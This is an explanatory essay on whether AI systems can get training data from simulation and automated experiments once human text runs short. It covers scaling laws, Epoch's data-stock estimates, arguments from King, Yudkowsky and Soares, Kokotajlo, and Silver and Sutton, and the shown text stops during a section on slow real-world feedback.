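# Simulation and experiment as sources of training data for AI: the case for a new way to scale, its cost and its limits

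## What it means for an AI system to make its own data

AI systems have learned most of what they can do from records that people had already made, such as web pages, books, computer code, photographs and video. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the clearest example. Their developers collect trillions of words and train the models to predict them, and the resulting models can write, translate and answer questions. Records like these are called observational data because the learner did not choose or change what happened in them.

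Some forecasters expect future AI systems to learn mainly from generated data, which an AI system or its developers produce by running a simulation or an experiment. A simulation is a computer program that works out how a system would behave, using rules or a learned model. An experiment is a deliberate change to a real system, followed by a measurement of the result. In the strong form of the forecast, machines will run both so fast and so accurately that observing the world will matter little by comparison. Much of the interest in this idea comes from a worry that there may not be enough existing records.

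### Why larger models need more text

A language model takes in text as tokens, chunks of characters that average about 0.8 of an English word. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. Software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the measure of error, called the loss, as the average over all tokens of −log P(x_t | x_<t), where P is the probability the model gave to token x_t after seeing the tokens before it. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one hundredth. Because the text itself supplies the correct token, nobody has to label it by hand, and almost any text can be used for training.

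Loss falls with scale in a regular way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for this, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain term by term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Scaling cannot reduce the loss below E, because the earlier words in a text rarely determine the next one. The term A/N^α is the loss added when a model is too small to hold all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little data. If β were 0.3, ten times more data would halve the last term, and halving it again would take another factor of ten. A bigger model doesn't reduce that term, so a developer who adds parameters without adding text gets less and less improvement for the money.

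Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. On Hoffmann's fit, a fixed amount of compute is best used at around 20 tokens per parameter. The data needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. Model size, data and compute are each a scaling axis, an input whose increase predictably improves AI systems. The hope is that generated data could allow scaling along the data axis to continue, or become a new axis.

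### How much human text there is

The data wall is the point at which the stock of useful human-made text is too small for larger training runs. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch, 2022; rewritten 2024) is the most detailed attempt to estimate when that will happen, and it compares the amount of text on the web with the amount that training runs need. It uses Google's index as a proxy for the searchable web, at about 250 billion pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. With the uncertainty in each figure included, the median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, and the 95 per cent range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. An upper bound that includes closed platforms and private messages is 3,100 trillion.

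Not all of this text is worth training on. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. They then raised the estimate, because a model can train on the same text more than once. In a summary published alongside the revision (2024), they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while they assumed that web text would grow by at most 10 per cent a year. If those trends held, a training run would use the whole stock some time between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 per cent range), with 2028 as the median. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 2,500 times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

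These dates are uncertain. In the 2022 version of the same forecast, high-quality text ran out by 2024. That date moved because researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could match or beat curated books and papers, which multiplied the stock of good text by five, and that repetition was less harmful than people had thought.

The date when text runs out also depends on overtraining, which means using more tokens per parameter than the 20 or so that make the best use of training compute. Developers overtrain because a smaller model costs less to run for millions of users. Overtraining by a factor of five raises the need for text by √5, or about 2.2 times, and brings the median date forward to 2027. At a factor of 100, the stock would have run out in 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold, but several of the largest developers do not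 publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders cannot tell how much the industry as a whole overtrains. Developers can instead train an oversized model on a fixed stock of text, which Epoch estimates would provide the equivalent of up to a hundredfold more compute before progress flattens.

The effect of repeating training data is harder to determine. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran the standard experiment in 2023, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) sums up their finding that about four passes over the same data do almost no harm, useful gains continue to about 16, and there are none beyond 40. In their formula, the value of each extra pass shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that it does become negative, because past some point a model starts to memorise its training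 text and gets worse on new text. Larger models reach that point sooner. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best choice under the original Chinchilla law was a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model did clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 (perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same kind of damage in 300-million-parameter models.

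This probably doesn't invalidate the Epoch estimate. In the simplest version of the Lovelace law, the damage grows with the number of extra passes times the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. A run at Epoch's exhaustion point would have perhaps 20 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, a ratio of 0.2, whereas the models in those head-to-head tests had ratios between about 0.8 and 4.4. Four passes over the good part of the web would then be fairly safe. But the formula was fitted on models of up to a billion parameters, and this run would be 20,000 times larger, so the result is only a rough guide.

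People also disagree about what counts as the stock of data. In Beam (2026), *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, Andy Beam, the technology chief of Lila Sciences, puts the entire internet at about 15 trillion tokens and calls it "largely exhausted". That is about a thirtieth of Epoch's median for the searchable web and equals the size of Llama 3's training set. The figure is hard to reconcile even with Common Crawl alone, and Lila, which runs automated laboratories, sells an alternative to internet data. By contrast, *FLUX* (2026) attributes the apparent shortage to crude filtering. Its pipeline extracted 50 billion usable tokens from a single web crawl, compared with 40 billion for a leading rival. That 25% gain covers about three months of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

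More human text could be bought. Epoch AI estimated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Using private messages and closed platforms would delay the point at which human text runs out by about a year and a half, if the law and the owners allowed it. Images and video may help more. In a separate study of the limits on training up to 2030, Epoch included them, estimated a supply equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, and expected electricity and chips to run short before data did. The limited supply of human text is therefore a reason to look for new data, especially in fields such as mathematics or medicine where text is already scarce, but it has not been shown that progress must stop by a particular date.

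### Four sources of data

Developers built today's models from observation, using data such as the web pages in Common Crawl. People wrote those pages for their own purposes, and a model trained on them gets whatever those people happened to write down.

An exact environment is a task, such as chess, whose rules a computer reproduces without error. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess against itself and trained on the outcomes, so each version supplied the games that the next one learned from. Timothy B. Lee points out in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that a computer that wins at chess has won the real game, even though its board is digital. Formal proofs and running code are also exact environments.

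Approximate physical simulation lacks this advantage because it imitates something outside the computer. To work out how air flows around a car, for instance, a program solves equations for the conservation of mass and energy and for Newton's second law. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes WindsorML, a dataset of such simulated airflows around many variants of a simple car-like body. Engineers use it to train surrogate models, which are neural networks that imitate a slow simulator with a fraction of the computation.

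The fourth source is physical experiment. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to build an "AI scientist", is setting up automated laboratories in which robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company promises gigabytes of data from a single experiment, including the failed attempts that scientists seldom publish. The company is describing its own plans, but its point about failures is fair, since a model trained only on journal papers learns mostly from what worked.

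Text that a language model writes for another model to learn from belongs on this list only if something outside the model checks it. OpenAI's systems alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, which over a year comes close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl. But models trained repeatedly on such output can drift towards bland and unrealistic text, as Villalobos and colleagues note. The successes have mostly been in mathematics, programming and games, where a proof checker, a test or a final score separates good attempts from bad ones.

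Simulation and experiment also serve different purposes. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), simulation derives what each competing hypothesis predicts, and experiment tests which hypothesis fits the world. If a simulator uses the wrong friction coefficient, running it a million times produces a million wrong results, and no one could detect the error from those results alone.

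A simulation's fidelity is how closely its results match what the real system would do. Fidelity falls whenever programmers leave something out, and Liu and David list the usual omissions: friction, air resistance, changes in lighting, and delays in sensors. Higher fidelity generally takes more computing, more measurements of the real system, or both.

Sim-to-real transfer means applying what a system learned from simulated data to the real world. It can work with a crude simulator if the crude parts do not matter to the task. Developers improve transfer by varying the simulated masses, frictions and lighting so that the system does not depend on any one setting. Transfer fails when the system has learned to exploit some feature of the simulator that the real world lacks.

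### The claim in four parts

Isaac King, a reader of Lee's newsletter, put the forecast in its simplest form. He argued that the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, so one could simulate physics and train a neural network on the results. This proposal and its laboratory counterpart, which generates data through experiments, combine four claims about generated data: that it is faster to get than observational data, more accurate, unlimited in supply, and useful to general AI systems. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. AlphaZero's chess games were fast to generate, exact, and limited in number only by the computing budget, but it learned only chess from them.

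Speed seems the easiest of the four to grant, at least for simulation, though some simulations run far slower than the events they imitate. How fast a simulation runs depends on how much computing power an accurate one needs. The speed of experiments depends on how many an automated laboratory can finish in a day, and on how long cells take to grow or alloys to cool. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI to speed up research enormously, discuss this limit in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that a better thinker needs fewer tests and can devise quicker ones.

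Accuracy can mean freedom from noise or fidelity to the real system, and the two are easily confused. A simulator outputs every quantity it tracks, at every step, without the noise of a real instrument, so its data are cleaner than any observation, but they may not match the real system. Materials science offers a good test of fidelity because researchers can train a model on computed properties and then compare its predictions with measured ones.

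The main attraction of generated data over web data is that there is no fixed stock to use up. But every sample uses processor time, or reagents and hours on a machine, so the supply is limited by how much somebody will pay for. Forecasts of spending and computing power up to 2030 put rough bounds on that amount. A model may also learn nothing from the millionth run of a simulator that it did not learn from the first thousand.

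The least certain part is whether such data would help general systems. The scaling law above describes loss on human text, and it doesn't guarantee that a trillion tokens of simulated airflow would lower that loss at all. Villalobos and colleagues left astronomical and other scientific data out of their stock because nobody had shown that it helps to train language models. Evidence on three questions is relevant here. The first is whether practice in exact environments such as code and proof makes a model better at anything else. The second is how well robots and driverless cars trained in simulation perform in the real world. The third is whether an experiment that the learner chose for itself teaches something, above all about cause and effect, that no record of other people's actions contains. David Silver and Richard Sutton suppose that it does in their essay on learning from experience.

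## The view that simulation can replace most observation

Timothy B. Lee argued in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, November 2023) that computers mastered chess because its rules are simple and both players can see the whole board, and that few real problems have these features. In a long comment under the essay, Isaac King disagreed and made the case for simulation with very few assumptions.

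### The world as a very large game

In his comment at Understanding AI, King sees no sharp distinction between chess and a world governed by physics, though he grants that the world is far bigger. A chess player has about 35 options at each move, while the observable universe has something like 10^80 particles. But even chess was too big for a computer to check every line of play, since looking just ten moves ahead means examining about 3 × 10^15 sequences. Programs instead ignored most of the sequences and estimated how good the remaining positions were. Early programs took their estimates from human players, who had learned by trial and error that a rook is worth about five pawns, and AlphaZero later learned its own from self-play. King infers that size alone is no barrier, because a system with good enough shortcuts doesn't have to search most of the possibilities. He would get those shortcuts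 by training on simulated physics, the proposal that Lee reports in Understanding AI.

Lee had also objected that real decisions involve hidden information. King answered with AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which plays the strategy game better than almost all humans although it cannot see most of what its opponent is doing. A player in that position assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible moves and picks the action with the best expected result, and King thinks military planners do much the same. This is a fair reply about planning, but it doesn't help much with training. AlphaStar could learn from millions of correct outcomes because the computer running StarCraft tracks every unit, including those hidden from the players, and calculates the true result of every battle. Military planners have no program that does this for a real war.

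King makes a different proposal in the same comment. He notes that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces more than a petabyte of data a day, and suggests that a large enough model trained on data like this would learn to predict physics, and human behaviour along with it, "since humans run on physics". A later reply in the thread argues that a program that applies the laws of physics directly cannot simulate a human being, or even a single molecule, whereas a network trained on the outcomes of many physics and chemistry experiments might learn to predict new outcomes without working through every particle. Those outcomes are measurements, so on this version of the argument a model needs a great deal of observation before it can start to replace further observation. Proton collisions are also very different from human behaviour, and King offers no evidence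 that a model trained on the first would learn about the second.

### Thinking in place of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader argument in their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, starting with an analogy for the need to wait for results. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no vehicle could cut it to less than an hour. For an AI system that thinks very quickly, experiments are like the hour in the shop. They then list several ways to reduce the time spent on experiments by thinking harder.

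One way to need fewer new observations is to reread old data, which may already contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 arcseconds a century, and Einstein's equations gave that figure with no constants to adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory before Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington confirmed it in 1919 by measuring how the sun bends starlight. They see refusing to give a theory credit for predicting old data as a crutch for scientists prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

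The example is a good one, though their dates need correcting. They say the test took eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The eight years count from a prediction he published in 1911, which gave only half the correct bending of light. He fixed the error by further thought before anyone had managed to measure the effect, which helps their case. But anyone who had trusted the best available reasoning in 1911 would have been wrong by a factor of two. Einstein could do without a new test only because astronomers had spent many decades recording Mercury's position. His theory also had very little freedom to fit the data by accident, which is seldom true of a theory about cells or economies.

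Another way is to find a faster test that is just as reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a civilisation with spaceflight could have checked relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. But this leaves out the work of developing the rockets and atomic clocks, which takes a lot of testing of its own.

A third option is to run many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if the tests share a flaw. Twenty-five runs of one simulator will all repeat its errors, just as 25 studies in the same strain of mouse will all mislead in the same way about a drug that acts differently in people.

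A fast thinker can also combine many questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards. People already do something like this when tests are expensive. The designers of a space probe plan for years and fit in as many instruments as they can, whereas software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Combining instruments on one probe saves launches, but the probe still has to make the measurements.

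Better equipment can speed up the experiments themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug a researcher wants to try, so that one request to a laboratory replaces many. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which they say people expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and machines. This shows that clever people can remove bottlenecks in a huge research project. But it is better evidence that measurement can be made faster than that it can be skipped, because they read DNA faster and deduced none of the sequence from chemistry. The "finished" genome of 2003 also lacked about 8 per cent of the sequence, mostly highly repetitive stretches. Researchers published the rest only in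 2022, after new machines could read much longer pieces of DNA.

The last option is to build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, but the usual history is that a test satellite launched in 1977 had a relativistic correction that engineers could switch on after launch. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time at nearly the predicted rate, and then turned the correction on. The design protected them if the theory was wrong, but they still ran the test. The number of possibilities to cover also grows quickly. One uncertain correction needs one switch, but a design that depends on ten separate yes-or-no questions has to allow for 1,024 combinations, and it still fails if the designer missed the question that mattered.

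The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a less demanding variant when Lee interviewed him for Understanding AI. A smarter designer, he said, could search many possible molecular structures for one "more robust to uncertainty", like Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them.

Most of these methods reduce the number of experiments or make them faster. Only rereading old data and designing for every case remove a test altogether, and rereading old data still relies on observations that somebody else has already made. Together, the methods are a strong argument that a very capable system would need far fewer experiments than human scientists do, but a weaker argument for simulation in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares mention simulation only briefly, noting that AI systems sometimes learn to control robots from simulation alone.

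### What a trillion times more computing might buy

Much of simulation's appeal is its speed. *As intelligence scales, so does physics simulation*, an anonymous blog post from Position Space, claims that physical interaction is at least a million times slower than simulating the same thing or thinking it through. The post gives no measurement to support this, and since speed depends on how detailed the simulation is, any such claim has to specify a computing budget.

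In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) asked what people could have built by the end of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. AlphaStar and GPT-3, an early large language model, each took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and a comparable project in his scenario would have 10^35. That is about two million times the training run at which Epoch expects human text to run out, so the post is best read as a thought experiment about what computing can do in principle. Two of his five answers are giant versions of AlphaStar and GPT-3, and the other three use simulation.

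Kokotajlo calls the engineering version Skunkworks. Engineers already simulate designs before building them, as SpaceX did with its Raptor rocket engine. He imagines simulations that use a million times more computing, and a search program that generates 1,000 variations of each design, keeps the best, and repeats this for 1,000 generations. The search multiplies the computing by another million, which brings the total to the full trillion. His precedent is a set of antennas that NASA flew on a spacecraft in the 2000s. An evolutionary program designed them by simulating candidates and altering the best ones. In tests on a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair that a contractor designed by conventional methods.

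The antennas show that search inside a simulator can beat human designers at a real task, but they are an unusually easy case. Physicists have known the equations for radio waves since the nineteenth century, and a small piece of bent wire takes little computing to simulate accurately. In many other problems, a million times more computing helps less than it seems to. Halving the spacing between grid points in a typical three-dimensional fluid simulation takes about 16 times as much computing, so a million times more computing makes the grid only about 32 times finer. Kokotajlo was himself unsure that Skunkworks would matter much. In a critical review posted below *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the reviewer complains that his scenarios list what goes in and leave the reader to imagine what comes out, and calls Skunkworks the clearest example.

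Crystal Nights, named after a short story, would use the compute budget to simulate evolution. Programmers would fill a planet-sized virtual world with simple creatures and let them evolve until some became intelligent. Kokotajlo bases his compute estimate on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors' populations together performed about 10^25 FLOP every second for a billion years, or roughly 10^41 FLOP in total. That is a million times more than his budget. He hopes to close the gap by starting with large-brained land animals, letting them grow big brains without needing more food, and selecting directly for intelligence, for instance with monoliths that give food to any creature that solves a puzzle. Cotra's figure covers only the brains, so simulating the virtual world would take additional compute. That world would have to be complicated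 enough to reward intelligence, but its physics wouldn't have to be accurate, so the programmers could choose laws that are easier to compute than the real ones. Crystal Nights might therefore produce a capable learner even if its simulator were useless for engineering, but the learner would still have to learn about the real world.

In the last scenario, Neuromorph, researchers scan a human brain, simulate something like it, and fill in whatever the scan missed with plausible guesses. At 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, a whole brain needs about 10^17 FLOP per second, or 10^25 FLOP per simulated year as Kokotajlo rounds it. The budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains. One reader replied that the same approach ought to work already for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Simulating 10,000 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP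 and cost around three dollars, yet as far as the reader knew, nobody had produced a convincing worm. Kokotajlo answered that he wanted a working mind rather than a faithful copy, and that worms might be harder to imitate because each neuron in such a small animal may have its own role. Even so, the example suggests that computing power isn't always enough and that someone also has to know what the neurons do.

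Kokotajlo estimated a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the five projects would lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He lowered the estimate to 80 per cent after hearing objections. Much of that probability comes from the two projects that scale up existing systems, so neither figure is a forecast for simulation alone.

### How accurate a simulation has to be

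A system that could simulate the physical world perfectly would need no laboratory. Defenders of simulation usually accept that a system below some level of fidelity would still need real experiments and have to wait for the results. The disagreement is about where that level lies and whether anyone could afford the computing to reach it.

The optimists argue that physicists already know the laws that govern almost everything an engineer or a biologist deals with. They think people run experiments mainly because their software is crude and their computers are slow, and that both will improve. One commenter at Understanding AI calls physical testing "a handy shortcut" for people without enough computing power, and cites skyscrapers as evidence. Engineers simulate a new tower and then build it once, without first testing a series of prototypes. The commenter asks why planning that can reduce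 the number of tests to one could never reduce it to zero.

Skyscrapers show that simulation can replace prototypes, but structural engineers can trust their models because their predecessors spent more than a century measuring how steel and concrete fail. For a tall building, engineers still drill into the ground on the site and often test a scale model in a wind tunnel. The commenter would probably accept this, since they suggested that an AI system should use the records of past tests instead of starting from nothing. Using those records makes the claim more believable but narrower, because it then applies best in fields where people have already taken the measurements. The optimists' hopes for computing power are harder to assess, because exact quantum calculations require far too much computation for all but small groups of atoms.

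Even with unlimited computing power, simulation could not replace all observation, because physical laws describe how a system changes but not what state it starts in. Countless kinds of living cell are physically possible, and nobody could work out from the equations alone which proteins a human liver cell makes or how they interact. Those facts depend on an evolutionary history that could have gone differently.

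Defenders of this view agree that no one will solve biology by simulating a human body atom by atom. But they think the existing scientific literature contains a large share of the contingent facts, and that a much better reasoner could get the rest from a small fraction of the experiments human scientists would run. This is plausible, but the forecast depends on how small that fraction is, which nobody has specified. A system that needed a hundredth as many experiments would transform medicine, but growing cells would still take up much of its time.

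The other answer is that a designer can work around ignorance. Suppose the energy needed to break a certain chemical bond varies by 5 per cent, for reasons too complicated to compute. A machine that applies 10 per cent more than the average will break it every time, even if its designer never learns the reasons. Bostrom's Lego bricks and the safety margins in ordinary engineering use the same idea. The required fidelity then depends on the task, and someone who is free to choose the design can pick one that a crude simulation predicts well enough. Medicine offers much less of that freedom, because a drug has to work in the cells that patients already have, even if those cells are hard to simulate.

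## The view that AI should learn by acting in the real world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should get most of their data by acting in the world and observing what happens. They use examples such as a health assistant that suggests a change to someone's routine, follows their sleep and heart rate for several months, and adjusts its advice. Such an assistant would need simulated cells less because it could learn from its own results. Both researchers work on reinforcement learning, in which a system, usually called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Silver led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at DeepMind, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to found reinforcement learning.

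Silver and Sutton divide the recent history and near future of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, researchers trained agents inside games and other simulators. In the era of human data, most of them switched to large language models. Silver and Sutton think the era of experience is about to begin, and they expect agents in it to generate far more data through their own actions than the human data used in today's systems.

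### Why skill at games did not spread

Reinforcement learning worked very well in simulators. Agents matched or beat strong human players at backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, and AlphaZero kept improving as its developers gave it a bigger network, more games and more time per move. Yet none of these agents became generally capable. Silver and Sutton attribute this to training on games, which are closed and have one precisely defined reward, while real life is open-ended and has many goals that are hard to define. An agent that earns reward only for winning at chess gets nothing for learning other skills, however many games it plays.

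This complaint applies even to a perfectly accurate simulation, as in chess. Isaac King's plan to train a network on simulated physics would face the same problem if the physics were right, because someone would still have to decide what the agent is trying to do and what counts as success.

Two of the successes on Silver and Sutton's list did reach the real world. OpenAI's robot hand learned in simulation and then solved a physical Rubik's cube, and DeepMind's software cut the cooling bill of Google's data centres by 40 per cent. The gap between simulation and reality could therefore sometimes be crossed. The more general failing was that each system could do only one narrow task.

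Someone who favours simulation could reply that the simulated worlds were too small. Silver and Sutton leave room for this reply. They cite their earlier "reward is enough" hypothesis, which holds that a single reward can produce broad intelligence if the environment is complex enough, because even a simple goal then requires many different skills. The hypothesis does not require the environment to be real. The advantage of the real world is that it is already complex, whereas programmers have to build a complex simulation and pay to run it.

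### What human data leaves out

Language models avoided the narrowness of game-playing agents because people have written about almost everything. Silver and Sutton accept that this was a great gain, but they think a system that imitates people will struggle to surpass them, and that models are already approaching the limit in mathematics, coding and science. They say developers have used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong model, and that progress from human data alone is slowing.

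They give no figures for this, and they mean something narrower than the stock of usable text that Epoch estimated. A model that can already solve undergraduate physics problems learns little from another undergraduate textbook. The stock of text a model can learn from therefore shrinks as the model improves, and could run out well before the stock of good text does.

A strong enough model will also outgrow a fixed recipe for synthetic data, but data from an agent's own attempts can get harder as the agent improves. The main example for this view is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program to check them.

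They also argue that even an unlimited supply of human text would not contain discoveries that nobody has made. Silver gave an example in an April 2026 interview, WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He says that a language model trained in a society that believed the earth was flat would go on believing it, however much it improved its own code, unless it could interact with the world.

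That seems too strong. Aristotle argued that the earth was round partly because it casts a curved shadow on the moon during an eclipse, and a good reasoner could have drawn the same conclusion from written records of eclipses. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about rereading old data. Silver's argument is stronger when the records don't contain the answer. Nobody could have worked out the charge of the electron from ancient texts, however long they thought about them, because nobody had yet done an experiment that depended on it.

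Some researchers at DeepMind and many at OpenAI and Anthropic expect language models to improve much further, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (January 2026). The two sides are closer than this suggests, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, especially on mathematics and code, and Silver and Sutton count that work as an early sign of the new era.

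### Four changes to how agents learn

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long, continuous streams of experience. A chatbot usually answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. A person learning Spanish remembers last month's mistakes and may do a dull exercise today to prepare for an exam next year. An agent with a continuous stream of experience could also remember its mistakes and choose actions whose benefits arrive only after months or years.

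Agents would also need to act and observe in more ways than by exchanging text with a user. Some agents can already run code, see whether it works, and operate a computer through its ordinary screen and keyboard. A scientific agent could read environmental sensors, point a telescope, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The most important change is to the reward. When developers train a language model on human preferences, a rater judges whether an answer looks good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say that it stops an agent from finding strategies that the rater would not recognise as better. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. These can still come from human opinions. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tastes good, while a cook who has only read the recipe has to guess.

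A general assistant can't pursue one fixed measurement, so they suggest a reward that adapts to its user. The reward at time t would be r_t = f(u_t, e_t), where u_t is the user's interactions with the agent, e_t is measurements from the environment, and f is a neural network. If the user asks to get fitter, f might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. The agent learns to increase r_t, while a slower process adjusts f whenever the user is unhappy with the results. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning that needs no human input.

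The last change is to planning. Silver and Sutton worry that a system trained to copy human reasoning will copy its mistakes too. A model trained on the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They want each agent to learn a world model, which predicts how the agent's actions will change its surroundings. The agent would try out plans in the model, carry out the best one, and correct the model when its prediction was wrong.

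A world model is a kind of simulation, so they object only to simulators that nobody checks against reality. They are not entirely consistent about this, because one of their examples of a grounded reward, for an agent looking for stronger materials, comes from a materials simulator. An agent trained on that reward would find a strong material only if the simulator was right.

### Silver's company

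Silver left DeepMind to put these ideas into practice at Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. He told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel, which has been a useful shortcut but will run out, and that systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable fuel. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic movement to new science through experience.

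Ineffable Intelligence's investors describe a more radical plan than the essay does. Writing for the venture capital firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will have no pre-training and no human data, and will learn from its actions "in a world built to teach it". That sounds like a simulated world. Lightspeed, another investor, mentions "engineering environments" on its page *Ineffable Intelligence*, and the recruitment site Fast AI Jobs listed a vacancy at the company for *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. Ineffable may therefore begin in simulation, as the game-playing agents did, and will have to show that a richer simulated world can produce the general ability that games could not.

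Huang and Lin's evidence comes from Go. They say that removing human games from training raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But DeepMind changed the network and the learning method at the same time. It also built AlphaGo Master, which had most of those improvements but still started from human games. AlphaGo Master was rated at about 4,860, and AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, at about 5,190. Most of the increase therefore came from other changes. Human data was unnecessary in Go and may have been a slight handicap, but Go is an exact environment.

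An isolated superlearner might rediscover prime numbers but not English, because English, like the proteins in a liver cell, is an accident of history. It would eventually have to learn such things from people or their records.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September, Kahn reported that six people had joined the company with the title of cofounder. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning.

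The money shows that investors believe in Silver, but it is weak evidence that the method works. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI laboratories that had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product.

### Laboratories as a source of experience

Other companies want to connect AI systems to real laboratories. Periodic Labs said in its 2025 launch statement that a laboratory gives an AI scientist the means to act, in addition to the large files and unpublished failures described earlier. It chose the physical sciences because experiments there are fairly quick and give fairly clear results. The company also hopes to use experiments to check an AI system's answers in physics and chemistry, as computers are used to check answers in mathematics and code.

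Andy Beam of Lila Sciences argues that training data is scarce, and he sees automated experiments as the next input to scale up after internet text. His figure for the size of the internet is low, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because even a much larger web would lack measurements of materials that nobody has made.

Google DeepMind gave a more ordinary reason when it announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain, closely integrated with its Gemini models. It said it wanted to find useful new materials, such as better superconductors, more quickly. Training data may be a by-product, but a laboratory like this could be worth building even if its results never improved a general model.

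All of these are statements of intent from organisations with something to sell or promote, and they are not evidence of how much data such laboratories produce. The reasoning is strongest for models of materials and chemistry. A laboratory also offers a much narrower range of experience than the world Silver and Sutton have in mind. Each experiment is short and ends with a definite measurement, which makes learning easier, but an agent that excels at making alloys could be as specialised as AlphaZero.

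### Slow, dangerous and misleading feedback

AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs because a computer checks a proof quickly. If each attempt took a day in the real world, a hundred million attempts would take one agent about 270,000 years, or 10,000 agents working in parallel about 27 years. An agent that already knew a lot would need fewer attempts, but each would still take a day.

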